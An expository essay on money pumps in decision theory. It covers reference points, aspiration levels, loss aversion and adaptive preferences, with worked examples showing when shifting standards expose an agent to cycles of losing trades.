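# Money pumps against reference-dependent preferences and adaptive aspiration levels

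## Reference points, aspiration levels and money pumps

A money pump is a repeatable series of trades, each of which an agent accepts willingly, that returns the agent to its starting position with less money. Philosophers and economists have used money pumps since the 1950s to test whether preferences are coherent, mostly for preferences that stay fixed. But many agents judge their results against a standard that shifts. An investor compares this year's return with last year's, and a shopkeeper compares the week's takings with those of the shop across the road. The question is whether a shifting standard is enough to expose an agent to a money pump, and whether fixing the standard in advance and never changing it would protect the agent.

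### Two kinds of standard

An aspiration level is the lowest payoff an agent counts as good enough. The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, took the idea from psychology. He saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do, or even can, put a value on every possible outcome and pick the best. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory, and he takes the first offer of at least $15,000. Economists now call this satisficing, though the word does not appear in the 1955 paper.

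One objection is that the seller would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon's main answer was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Looking for something good enough also saves much work. Simon tried it on two chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ variations, and had to examine fewer than 100.

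He expected the level to change. An agent's aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it struggles to find them. An adaptive threshold is a level that moves with past results, expectations or rivals' results, while a fixed threshold is one that the agent sets in advance and does not revise.

An appendix to Simon's paper shows that a threshold set in advance can still differ from day to day. A seller who knows the odds can work out the best acceptance price for each day by starting from the last. Suppose that he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and must sell by the third day. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day he should refuse anything lower. That makes waiting on the first day worth $16,000, which becomes the first day's price. The price drops as the deadline nears, but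 he could have written down the whole schedule before the first offer. Simon thought that real sellers rarely know the odds, and that they instead start high and adjust as offers come in.

A reference point is the level against which an agent counts outcomes as gains or losses. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) built a theory of risky choice on it in *Prospect Theory*. Older theory treats a $20 bet on a coin toss as a choice between one's present wealth and an even chance of being $20 richer or $20 poorer. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called this psychologically unrealistic because people usually think of small stakes as gains and losses rather than as states of wealth.

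In prospect theory a value function therefore measures changes from the reference point. Each further dollar of gain or loss matters less the further it lies from that point (diminishing sensitivity), and losses weigh more than equal gains (loss aversion). A simple version, with square roots for easy arithmetic, is:

value of gaining x = √x
value of losing x = −λ√x

Here λ is the loss aversion coefficient, which is how many times more heavily a loss weighs than an equal gain. With λ = 2, the coin bet is worth ½√20 − ½ · 2√20, or about −2.2, so the agent turns it down. In the full theory, people also overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

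A seller with an aspiration level of $15,000 treats every price as either acceptable or not, so $16,000 and $25,000 are equally fine to him and $14,000 is no better than $5,000. If $15,000 is instead his reference point, he values each price as a gain or loss relative to it. He then sees $25,000 as a bigger gain than $16,000, though not ten times as valuable, and $14,000 as a small loss that he might well accept.

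### The standard money pump

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a version of the money pump with prices. Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He owns a C and has $100. A trader offers him a B for his C and a dollar, and Alex agrees because B is worth over a dollar more to him than C. The trader then offers an A for the B and another dollar, and Alex agrees again. Finally, Alex trades the A and a third dollar for a C. He now has the computer he began with and $97, and the trader can start over. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* quotes the original story from 1955, in which an academic pays his department head $25 at a time to move between three job offers.

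The fee matters because an agent who swapped but never paid would lose nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, so they would still prefer it after paying a small enough fee.

Preferences like Alex's are less absurd than they look. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar in those cases. She can tell one lump from three, and prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. So she prefers one to two, two to three, and three to one. Alex's preferences violate acyclicity, the condition that nobody who makes a series of willing exchanges ends up strictly preferring what they started with. He willingly exchanges C for B and B for A, but strictly prefers C to A.

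The trader's profit depends on several assumptions. Alex acts on the ranking he has at the moment of each offer, and treats each trade as if it were the only one he would make. The trader knows Alex's ranking, so he knows which computer to offer next. The ranking stays the same throughout the trades.

### When the standard moves

That last assumption fails for an agent whose standard changes. Its preferences can form a loop over time even if they contain none at any single moment.

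Suppose that Dana values money by the square-root function above, with λ = 2, and can have either $100 in cash or a ticket with an even chance of $200 or nothing. With a reference point of zero, the cash is worth 10 to her and the ticket about 7, so she prefers the cash. If her reference point rises to $200, any smaller amount counts as a loss. The cash now falls $100 short and is worth −20, while the ticket, which may fall $200 short or not at all, is worth about −14, so she prefers the ticket. A trader can charge her a dollar to swap the ticket for cash when her reference point is zero, and another dollar to swap back when it is $200. If her reference point then returns to zero, he can repeat the cycle.

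Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, cite much experimental evidence that a change of reference point often reverses people's preferences, and they extend the idea from gambles to ordinary goods. But a reversal alone is not a money pump. If Dana's reference point rises once and stays up, she loses two dollars and no more. To keep taking her money, the trader needs her reference point to come back down, and he needs to predict or cause its movements.

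So it matters what moves the agent's reference point or aspiration level. Past outcomes can, as when Simon's seller gets choosier after a run of good offers. The agent's own expectations can too, so a worker who was counting on a $1,000 bonus may experience $500 as a loss. So can rivals' results, as when a fund manager considers a 6% return a failure because competing funds made 9%. A trader can influence past outcomes directly by opening with a few generous deals. He has less control over what rivals earn, though he may be able to choose which of them the agent hears about. Expectations differ from both because they depend partly on the agent's own plans, so expecting to make a trade may change what it is worth to her.

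### Cycles, bad bargains and missed gains

A changing aspiration level can harm an agent without exposing him to a money pump. Suppose the house in Simon's example would normally fetch about $15,000, but after a month of poor offers the owner lowers his acceptance price to $11,000 and sells. He has made a bad bargain, but the buyer cannot repeat it because the owner has no house left to sell. Or suppose a neighbour gets $20,000, and the owner raises his own price to match and turns down $16,000, the best offer he ever gets. He has passed up a gain, but nobody has taken money from him. To be money-pumped, he would have to sell at $11,000, buy the same house back at $15,000 once his aspiration level had recovered, and then lower it and sell at $11,000 again.

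The cycle is much harder to demonstrate than the other two. An experimenter has to show that people return to the same holding with less money and are ready to repeat the trades. Writers often cite single preference reversals and refusals of profitable swaps as if they showed this, but they do not. Gustafsson draws a similar distinction. He thinks giving an exploiter something for nothing is worrying in a different way from making a series of choices that turns out worse than another series would have. He therefore rejects one proposed pump, because its victim always pays for what she ends up with but may like it better than what she had, and the exploiter may have to give up goods of his own to get her money.

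An agent can suffer severe harm without being money-pumped. The *Dynamic Choice* entry retells Warren Quinn's story of the self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with 1,001 settings. Each week he can earn $10,000 by turning the current up by an amount too small to feel, but he can never permanently turn it back down. Every step looks worth taking, yet if he takes them all he ends in excruciating pain that he would not have chosen for any fortune. This is not a money pump, because no trader profits and the process cannot be repeated.

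### Agents who look ahead

Alex might notice what is going on. How well an agent protects itself depends on how it treats its own future choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains the options through Ulysses, who has to sail past the Sirens. He would most like to sail home unbound, next best is to sail home tied to the mast, and worst is to stay on their island for good. But once he hears the song, he will want to stay. A naive Ulysses does not foresee this change, so he leaves himself free and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees it and orders the crew to tie him up. A resolute Ulysses leaves himself free, hears the song and still keeps to his plan to sail home.

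Philosophers disagree about whether the resolute course makes sense. According to the *Decision Theory* entry, it is not a separate option for Ulysses, since the song has changed what he wants and choosing against one's own preferences seems to defy the notion of preference. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier, as the *Dynamic Choice* entry explains, reply that a rational agent will sometimes stick to a plan it did well to adopt, even when its present preferences point elsewhere. Gustafsson sides with the sceptics, arguing that an agent that escapes a pump by taking on new preferences has conceded that something was wrong with the old ones. A shift of reference point can change what an agent wants much as the song does, so the same dispute applies to anyone who resolves to keep a threshold fixed.

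Sophistication is enough to protect Alex from the standard pump. If he knows the whole series of offers, he can reason backward from the last one. Holding an A, he would pay a dollar for the C, so accepting the second trade would leave him with a C and $97. He would rather stop with a B and $99, so he will refuse the second trade. The first trade therefore gets him a B for a dollar, and he accepts it.

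The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered with a more persistent trader, whose pump foresight cannot stop. Gustafsson's version of it has the trader repeat the offers that the agent turns down. The weak spot is that the victim has to go on trusting his own good sense even at points he could reach only by a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a design without that flaw, which Gustafsson's book calls the Upfront Money Pump. Applied to Alex, who again starts with a C and knows everything in advance, it goes like this:

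1. The trader offers to go away for a dollar, leaving Alex his C.
2. If Alex refuses, the trader offers him an A for the C, free of charge.
3. If Alex refuses that as well, the trader offers him a B for the C, also free.

The offers end once Alex accepts one. At the third offer he would take the B, because he prefers B to C. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting a B, and since he prefers A to B, he would accept the A. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting an A, and he prefers keeping his C to getting an A even if keeping it costs him a dollar. So he pays the dollar, although he could have kept the C for free by refusing all three offers. With a longer chain of offers, and preferences that hold despite a penny's difference at each step, Gustafsson raises the payment above $1,000,000.

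He aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and he says explicitly that he is not defending pumps as practical schemes. He would not be troubled to learn that real people escape them, because someone who revises her preferences to stop the losses has learned that those preferences were irrational. Such escapes do matter to the separate question of whether anyone actually loses money this way.

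Gustafsson also holds the agent's ranking constant, so his result does not carry over directly to Dana. Alex pays because his current ranking contains a loop, while Dana's does not. She needs to foresee where her reference point will be when the next offer comes. If she holds the ticket and knows that she would later pay to get it back, she will refuse to swap it for cash. She then keeps her two dollars and the ticket, although at that moment she likes the ticket less than the cash.

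## Theory: when loss aversion blocks a cycle of trades and when it does not

Dana lost money because her reference point rose and fell between offers. Trading alone can also move a reference point, because people get used to what they own, and each trade then sets the reference point for the next. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) gives such a person a separate ranking of bundles of goods for every reference point. Someone who swaps a mug for chocolate goes from ranking all bundles as a mug owner to ranking them as a chocolate owner. Each ranking is consistent on its own, so a cycle can arise only from moving between rankings.

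It isn't always clear what the reference point is. In Munro and Sugden's example, a man who buys a newspaper every morning walks up to the news-stand without one. The paper is a gain if his reference point is what he owns, but going without it is a loss if his reference point is what he usually has. For a quick series of trades, Munro and Sugden take the reference point to be what the person owns, since in experiments a few minutes of ownership seem to be enough to shift preferences. A reference point based on habit would move more slowly, so a trader would have to wait for it to shift between offers.

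### A proof for the simplest case

Suppose that an agent judges a trade in two ways. She looks at how it changes the total value of what she owns, and she also looks at it as a set of gains and losses, with the losses weighted by λ. Most recent models combine the two, as Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, note. If the value of one good doesn't depend on how much she has of the others, a trade is worth

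(G − L) + η(G − λL)

where G is the value of the goods she receives, L is the value of the goods she gives up, and η is the weight she puts on gains and losses as such. Keeping what she has is worth zero, so she strictly prefers to trade when the total is positive.

Suppose a trader leads her through a series of trades that ends where it began. Every good returns to its original amount, so she lost as much of it along the way as she gained. Let S be the total value of her gains over all trades and goods. Her losses then also total S. The first terms add up to S − S = 0, and the second terms add up to η(S − λS) = η(1 − λ)S, which is zero or negative if λ is at least 1. But if she strictly preferred every trade, each trade's total would be positive, and so would their sum. This is a contradiction, so no such cycle exists when λ is at least 1.

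If she also ends up a dollar short, as in a money pump, the result is stronger, because money is one of the goods and the extra dollar of loss lowers the sum further.

When λ is at least 1, G − λL is no larger than G − L, so the whole expression can be positive only if G is larger than L. The agent therefore accepts a trade only when it raises the intrinsic value of what she owns, which also protects her from single bad trades by that standard. She does not need to remember earlier offers or anticipate later ones, whereas Alex had to reason backward from the last offer to escape the standard pump.

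### A mug at different levels of loss aversion

Suppose a mug has an intrinsic value of $5 and η is 1. An agent who buys the mug for p dollars gains the mug and loses p dollars, so the purchase is worth (5 − p) + (5 − λp). This is positive when p is below 10/(1 + λ), which is her willingness to pay. If she sells the mug for p dollars, the sale is worth (p − 5) + (p − 5λ). This is positive when p is above 5(1 + λ)/2, which is her willingness to accept.

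| λ | Willingness to pay | Willingness to accept | Result for a trader who sells her the mug and buys it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $5.56 | $4.50 | gains up to about $1.06 a round |
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | breaks even at best |
| 2 | $3.33 | $7.50 | loses at least $4.17 a round |

With λ at 0.8, losses weigh less than gains, so the agent enjoys swapping for its own sake. A trader can sell her the mug for just under $5.56, buy it back for just over $4.50, and repeat. With λ at 2, she asks more than twice as much to give up the mug as she would pay to get it, which is an endowment effect. This gap protects her from the pump but also makes her pass up gains. If she owns the mug, which is worth $5 to her, she turns down $7 for it. Someone else with the same λ who values the mug at $10 would pay at most $6.67, so they can't agree on a price even though the mug is worth twice as much to the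 buyer.

λ may differ from good to good without harming the proof, provided that it is at least 1 for each of them. The proof does depend on the reference point being what the agent owns. If something else moves it, as with Dana, the gains and losses she counts along the way no longer have to cancel.

### How diminishing sensitivity lets the cycle back in

The proof also assumed that a gain counts the same whether it arrives all at once or in pieces. This assumption fails in prospect theory, because diminishing sensitivity makes two separate gains of one unit worth more than a single gain of two. It also makes one loss of two units hurt less than two separate losses of one. A trader can exploit this by giving the agent something bit by bit and taking it back all at once.

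Munro and Sugden show that the theory of Tversky and Kahneman (1991), which has both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, allows cycles. Their example has two goods and the three bundles (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), where (1,3) means one unit of good 1 and three of good 2. The agent adds up the values of the changes, with no separate term for intrinsic value.

| Trade | Change in good 1 | Change in good 2 | Total |
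|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) to (2,2) | gains 1, worth 12 | loses 1, worth −10 | 2 |
| (2,2) to (3,1) | gains 1, worth 12 | loses 1, worth −10 | 2 |
| (3,1) to (1,3) | loses 2, worth −14 | gains 2, worth 17 | 3 |

The trader strictly prefers every trade and ends up where she started. She is loss averse throughout, since losing one unit of good 1 is worth −13 to her and gaining one is worth 12, while losing two units of good 2 is worth −18 and gaining two is worth 17. But she gains good 1 in two steps worth 24 in total and gives it up in one large loss worth −14, for a net gain of 10. She loses good 2 in small steps and gets it back in one large one, for a net loss of only 3.

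Loss aversion in this example is mild, with losses weighing between 6% and 11% more than equal gains. If they weighed twice as much, she would refuse the first trade. But even strong loss aversion does not always block a cycle. Suppose that for Omar gaining n chocolate bars is worth √n and losing n bars is worth −2√n, while each dollar gained is worth 1 and each dollar lost is worth −2. He will pay up to 50 cents for one bar. A trader sells him 25 bars, one at a time, for 49 cents each, or $12.25 in total, and Omar gets used to each new bar before the next offer. Losing all 25 bars together is worth −10 to him, so he will sell them all for $10.01. He ends up with no chocolate and $2.24 less than he started with, even though his λ is 2. The scheme becomes profitable at about 17 bars, when the total he has paid for single bars exceeds the price he will accept for all of them together.

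This scheme works partly because Omar values chocolate and money differently. If money had the same square-root value for him, he would pay no more than 25 cents for a bar and want over $100 for the 25 bars, so the scheme would fail. With more goods, the trader doesn't need this difference. For example, if there are six goods, all with Omar's values for chocolate, the trader can offer him one unit each of five goods for five units of the sixth. Each trade is worth 5 − 2√5, or about 0.5, to him, so he accepts. After six such trades, each taking a different good from him, he holds exactly what he started with.

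An agent of this kind is protected if its value function is concave from the largest loss to the largest gain, so that each further unit is worth no more than the one before. With such a function, the average value of several changes is never more than the value of the average change. Around a cycle, the average change in each good is zero, and a change of zero has zero value, so the trades cannot all be worth more than zero. Munro and Sugden note this result for strictly concave functions. The mug buyer's value function, made of straight lines with a kink at zero, is also concave when λ is at least 1. Prospect theory's value function is not concave, because it flattens out for large losses.

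Munro and Sugden doubted that real people trade in cycles like this. If people did, goods would keep circulating until transaction costs stopped them, and Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that this happens. They also argued that diminishing sensitivity to losses does not help explain the reference-point effects that experiments had found in choices between goods. That is a reason to leave it out of a theory of consumer choice, but it is weaker evidence that people are safe from money pumps, since Munro and Sugden accepted that people show diminishing sensitivity to losses when they gamble.

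### Acyclicity as an assumption

Munro and Sugden replaced Tversky and Kahneman's conditions with a simpler set. For any given reference point, the agent's preferences have all the usual textbook properties, and small changes of reference point change them only slightly. The remaining condition, weak acyclicity, is that no series of willing exchanges may leave the agent strictly preferring what she started with. This is the condition that Alex's preferences violated, applied to someone whose reference point changes with every trade.

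They assume this condition rather than derive it from loss aversion. The condition directly rules out money pumps, so their theory is not evidence that people with reference-dependent preferences are safe from them. They give three reasons for assuming it. People who trade in markets might learn to avoid preferences that others can exploit. Standard consumer theory already excludes cycles for fixed preferences. Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, makes people more reluctant to take each step of a cycle.

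The last reason is strong for cycles of two trades, because an agent who would swap a mug for chocolate and then swap back shows the opposite of status quo bias. It is weaker for longer cycles, as their own three bundles illustrate. At (2,2), going back to (1,3) would be worth −13 + 9 = −4, so the agent would refuse. She would also refuse to reverse either of the other two trades. She therefore shows status quo bias in every pair of bundles but still makes all three trades in the cycle.

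To prove that preferences can meet all their conditions and still depend on a reference point, Munro and Sugden give an example based on a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution. An agent who holds r ranks each bundle x by

u(x, r) = A(r) · [Σ γᵢ rᵢ^(ρ−β) xᵢ^β]^(1/β)

The sum runs over the goods. The γs are fixed weights that add up to 1, and A(r) only sets the scale. The numbers ρ and β, with β no larger than ρ and ρ below 1, govern how readily she replaces one good with another, β in the short run and ρ in the long run. When β is smaller than ρ, owning more of a good makes it count for more. Behind these shifting rankings lies one that never shifts:

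V(x) = [Σ γᵢ xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Munro and Sugden show that an agent strictly prefers to exchange r for x only if V(x) is higher than V(r), where V does not depend on the reference point. Every such trade raises V, so no series of them can bring her back to where she started.

Suppose, for example, that two goods have equal weights, ρ is ½ and β approaches zero. V is then (½√x₁ + ½√x₂)², which equals 4 at both (4,4) and (1,9). But while she holds (4,4), she ranks bundles by the product of the two amounts, so she will not move to (1,9), where the product is 9 instead of 16. To give up three units of good 1, she wants at least twelve more of good 2, although five would keep V unchanged.

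A patient trader can get the three units for little more than five, instead of twelve, by trading in tiny steps and letting the agent get used to each new bundle. Munro and Sugden observe that an agent with these preferences will accept a series of such exchanges that keeps her as close as one likes to her original level of V. She ends near (1,9), which she would have refused at the start because she ranked it below (4,4). This is not a money pump, because V has risen slightly and no further trades she would accept can take her back to (4,4).

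Munro and Sugden also show that if a trader can keep exchanging within a fixed budget and takes a fair part of the gains on offer each time, her holdings approach the set of bundles that she would want to keep once she had them. Weak acyclicity doesn't guarantee that she settles on one of these bundles. She may keep circling close to them unless her preferences satisfy a stronger version of the condition.

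### Can acyclicity be derived?

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) looked for a simpler condition that would rule out cycles, starting from a comparison of just two bundles. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x also prefers y to x once used to y. For example, a Berliner with adaptive preferences who would rather live in Paris will not wish to be back in Berlin after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case.

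He calls a series of bundles an improving sequence if the agent prefers each one to its predecessor while she is used to the predecessor. The question is whether an improving sequence can return to its start. Adaptive preferences alone don't prevent this, as he shows with three baskets:

- someone used to A ranks B first, then A, then C;
- someone used to B ranks C first, then B, then A;
- someone used to C ranks A first, then C, then B.

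The preferences are adaptive for every pair, and yet she moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A.

His first theorem excludes such cases with three further conditions. Continuity means that a small change in the bundles or in her tastes does not overturn a strict preference. Non-satiation means that she always prefers a bundle with more of everything. Regularity means that the indifference curves through the same bundle for two different states of her taste, each joining bundles she likes equally in that state, either coincide or meet only at that bundle. If there are two goods and her tastes adjust fully to her holdings by the next period, these conditions and adaptive preferences together imply that no improving sequence is circular.

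Loss aversion makes the preferences of Munro and Sugden's three-bundle agent adaptive for every pair of bundles, because reversing a swap would always lose her more than the swap gained her. If her values rise smoothly with the amounts she gains, her preferences also satisfy continuity and non-satiation. She still trades in a cycle, so she must violate regularity. An experiment that finds people reluctant to reverse their trades supports adaptive preferences but does not test regularity.

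With more than two goods, the theorem needs another condition, which von Weizsäcker calls a triangle inequality. If she can improve from x to z through a detour, she must also be able to do so through a mixture of x and z. He considers this condition natural for people who resist change, since moving to the mixture requires less change. When tastes adjust gradually in continuous time, he also needed a smoothness assumption to get the result.

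Conversely, suppose that no improving sequence is circular, that continuity and non-satiation hold, and that what the agent ends up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial tastes. Then, by the second theorem, her preferences are adaptive, and there is a fixed function V, much like the one in the CES example, such that V(y) is higher than V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. So under these conditions she behaves over the long run as if she had fixed preferences, however much her tastes shift from one trade to the next.

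The earlier *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) describes the opposite kind of person, who values a thing less once she has it. She likes change for its own sake, and others may be able to lead her in a circle of apparent improvements. For example, the mug buyer with λ = 0.8 wants to buy the mug for $5, then sell it back at the same price, then buy it again.

How many people have adaptive preferences is an empirical question. Von Weizsäcker thinks nearly everyone does, and the latest statement of the theory, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024), presents the experimental findings against fixed preferences as consistent with adaptive ones. One of his arguments is that human behaviour would be unpredictable if preferences were the opposite of adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, a comment on the theory,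 Vanberg finds this unconvincing because much behaviour is unpredictable anyway and other theories could explain the predictable part. But Vanberg accepts that habit formation and the known biases toward past choices fit the hypothesis.

Vanberg's other objections concern whether a rise in V makes someone better off. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose an improving sequence over staying where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change on the way. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. He also sees a danger of paternalism. If V ranks z above x, a government might force z on someone who would accept it by small steps but refuses to move there directly. Similarly, the agent at (4,4) refuses a bundle such as (1,10), although V ranks it higher. The theorems show that a trader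 cannot bring her back to (4,4) with less money, but they don't show whether she was right to refuse (1,10).

### Later models of status quo bias

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, get the same protection by modelling the status quo differently. Their agent has one fixed utility ranking and, when she owns nothing, picks the option it ranks highest. When she already owns something, she considers only the options that appeal to her given what she owns, and picks the highest-ranked of those. An employee might turn down a job that she would have taken if she were unemployed, because it doesn't appeal to her given her current job.

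One of Masatlioglu and Ok's axioms links their agent's trades to the fixed ranking. If she gives up x for y, she would also choose y over x with no starting point, and if she would choose y over x with no starting point, she keeps y when she owns it. So whenever she strictly prefers to trade, she moves up the fixed ranking, and a series of such trades can never bring her back to where she started. The three-bundle agent is also biased toward the status quo, but her trades don't follow a fixed ranking. Masatlioglu and Ok's agent can still lose out, but only by missing gains, as when the employee stays in the worse job.

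Masatlioglu and Ok also show that status quo bias need not produce an endowment effect. Someone may be reluctant to switch and still name the same price for buying a thing as for selling it. Masatlioglu and Ok think it is a mistake to treat the two as one phenomenon, as economists often do.

An agent can avoid cycles and still regret her choices. To exclude this, Sagi (2006) proposed in *Anchored preference relations* that if an agent picks one of two options and it becomes her reference point, she should not then wish she had picked the other. Many theories violate this condition, including cumulative prospect theory (the later version of prospect theory) and every theory in which the agent can always be made slightly better off and all indifference surfaces are smooth.

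The CES agent also fails Sagi's condition, which rules out a loss that acyclicity allows. If she holds (4,4) and is offered a free swap for either (3,7) or (2,10), she takes (3,7), since 3 × 7 is 21 and 2 × 10 is 20. But now that she owns more of good 2, she gives it more weight and prefers (2,10). A trader can then charge her a small fee for a bundle she could have had for free. He cannot repeat this from the same starting point, because V rises from 4 to about 4.8 with her first choice and would be about 5.2 at (2,10) before the fee.

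It is hard to tell from what real buyers purchase whether they have the kind of preferences that make cycles possible. Blow and Crawford prove that if researchers cannot predict the reference points precisely from the data, they can construct reference-dependent preferences that fit any record of purchases. Blow and Crawford also prove that even when researchers know the reference points, they can fit virtually any record unless they assume constant sensitivity, which means that preferences may depend on which goods count as gains and which as losses, but not on how far away the reference point is.

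Unlike the mug buyer, Omar does not have constant sensitivity, so an economist who assumes it to make a model testable has already ruled out his weakness. Without that assumption, the economist cannot tell from a record of purchases whether the weakness is there. Blow and Crawford add that all applications so far have kept further restrictions without testing them, including the one that each good's value is independent of the others, on which the λ proof also relies.

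## Theory: accept-or-reject thresholds that follow past results or rivals

The mug buyer, Omar and the CES agent all prefer more of a good to less, but Simon's house seller is indifferent between all offers that reach his aspiration level of $15,000. Von Weizsäcker's first theorem, which rules out cycles for people with adaptive preferences, assumes non-satiation, so it does not cover him. He also violates the theorem's continuity condition, because he strictly prefers $15,000 to $14,000 but loses that preference if the higher offer drops by a dollar.

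The argument from concave value functions does not cover him either, because his value function is a step, flat on either side of the threshold. A small gain that takes him over the threshold matters a great deal to him, while a large loss that leaves him above it does not matter at all, so the values of his trades need not cancel out around a cycle. This does not prove that he can be money-pumped. He is at risk when the threshold moves, but while it stays fixed nobody can lead him around a cycle at a loss, because he will never pay to leave an acceptable item or willingly go back to an unacceptable one.

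### A cycle driven by rivals

Suppose Mira's threshold is the last figure she heard for her rivals' results. She owns an item worth $100, and a trader owns a similar one worth $120.

1. The trader tells her that her rivals are at $120. Her threshold rises to $120 and her own item now falls short, so she pays $5 to swap it for his.
2. The trader then tells her that her rivals are at $90. Her threshold falls to $90 and both items are now good enough, so she accepts $1 to swap back.

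Mira has her old item again and is $4 poorer. The trader has his own item back and can start over, so ten rounds cost her $40.

Mira gains $15 from the first trade, because she pays $5 for $20 of extra value. She loses $19 on the second, where she gives up that extra value for $1. The trader therefore takes a risk every time he hands over the better item, because she could stop trading and keep her gain.

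Mira is indifferent between the two items when she swaps back, but with the dollar she strictly prefers both trades. The cycle therefore meets the stricter requirement for a money pump, that the agent wants to make each trade. The online essay *Money pumping* also counts a series of trades as a money pump if the agent finds at least one trade advantageous and is indifferent to the rest. By that definition, the trader would not need to offer the dollar.

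### What the cycle depends on

The cycle works only if Mira is indifferent above her threshold. If she cared about the full value of what she owns, she would want at least $20 to swap back, and the trader would lose at least $15 a round.

A milder remedy is a tie-break rule under which Mira takes the better of two good-enough items when doing so is free. She would then refuse to hand back the $120 item for nothing. But if the trader offers a dollar for it, keeping it means passing up the dollar, so the rule no longer applies. The tie-break reduces his profit from $5 a round to $4 but does not stop the cycle. To stop it, Mira would have to compare $120 with $101 and keep the larger, which means giving up her indifference above the threshold. She would also have to give it up below the threshold, because if the trader reports rivals at $150, both items fail, and if all failures are alike to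 her, she takes the dollar.

The cycle also requires Mira to ignore the fee when she compares an item with her threshold. Suppose instead that she subtracts everything she has paid from the value of what she owns. Paying $5 for the $120 item would leave her at $115, which is below her threshold, so she refuses. The trader can still get her to swap by offering an item worth $125. After swapping back she is at $96, which is above $90. A second round, with an even better item, takes her to $92. A third would take her to $88, so she refuses to swap back and keeps the better item. Her total loss cannot exceed the difference between $100 and the lowest rival result she is willing to believe.

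Finally, the trader controls what Mira hears. As with Dana's reference point, the figure has to come back down. If her rivals' results really rise to $120 and stay there, Mira pays $5 once and keeps an item that is worth the price. The trader doesn't need control if he can predict the figure, for example because rivals earn $120 every December and $90 every January. He can also avoid lying if he can choose which rival to mention.

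Exploiters may also influence a signal through their own trades. Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026), a note from an investment firm, describes a hypothetical market with three investors and a single risky asset, which costs $100 and pays no income. Mr. X estimates the asset's future return from its return over the past year. The other two, Ms. Ping and Mr. Pong, want to pump him. Since they are the only other traders, their trades help shape the price history he relies on. Mr. X adjusts his beliefs rather than a threshold, but like Mira, he takes his signal from people who profit from his response.

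Someone who controls a signal can harm a consumer without making her pay to go round a cycle. In an example by von Weizsäcker, a consumer's tastes can settle at either of two points on the same budget, one of them worse by the fixed ranking V. An advertiser who shifts her starting tastes far enough can make her settle at the worse point. Von Weizsäcker suggests that such advertising may be illegitimate, and gives cigarettes as a possible case.

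Choices can also cycle without anyone exploiting the person who makes them. Day (1986), in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, showed that when preferences depend on experience and prices adjust, rational choices can follow a cyclic or irregular sequence, even if the person's habits would be stable in a fixed environment. So someone who keeps switching between two goods may just be responding to prices, and an observer would have to check whether she loses money in each cycle.

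### Thresholds that follow the agent's own results

A simple rule for a threshold that follows past results is

a(t+1) = a(t) + β(x(t) − a(t))

where a(t) is the threshold in period t, x(t) is the result in that period, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap that the agent closes each time. Suppose that Mira now uses this rule with β = 0.2, her threshold starts at 90 and her results stay at 80. The threshold falls to 88, then 86.4, then 85.1, and it keeps approaching 80 without going below it. A buyer who offers her $86 for something she owns hears three refusals and then an acceptance. If she could have found someone willing to pay $90, she has made a bad bargain, but she has not gone round a cycle.

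To turn this into a cycle, the trader would have to raise her threshold again, and under this rule only good results can raise it. Suppose her results are payments from him, and he wants to move her threshold from 100 to 120 and back. He can pay her $200 in one period, which raises it by 0.2 × 100 = 20, and $20 in the next, which lowers it by 20. He has then paid $220, $20 more than if he had paid her $100 both times, and the two swaps earn him only $4.

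Spreading out the payments would not help him. If the threshold ends where it began, Mira's results along the way must add up to the same total as her thresholds. If the threshold has to reach 120 and never falls below 100, completing the cycle costs him at least $20 extra, whereas telling Mira about her rivals costs him nothing. He could still profit if her results rose and fell for other reasons and he only had to wait. But if he has to move the threshold with his own money, he pays more to raise it and less to lower it, so the greater danger for Mira is that she will gradually accept less, rather than go round a cycle.

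### Risk taking

A change of threshold also affects how much risk an agent takes. March (1988) connected the two in *Variable risk preferences and adaptive aspirations*. With a threshold of $90, Mira will not exchange a sure $100 for a gamble that might leave her with nothing. With a threshold of $120, the sure $100 falls short, so she prefers any chance of reaching $120. If she ignores the fee when comparing outcomes with the threshold, she will give up her $100 item and pay $5 for a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $120. The ticket is worth $12 on average, so she loses $93 on average in this one trade, as much as in 23 rounds of the cycle.

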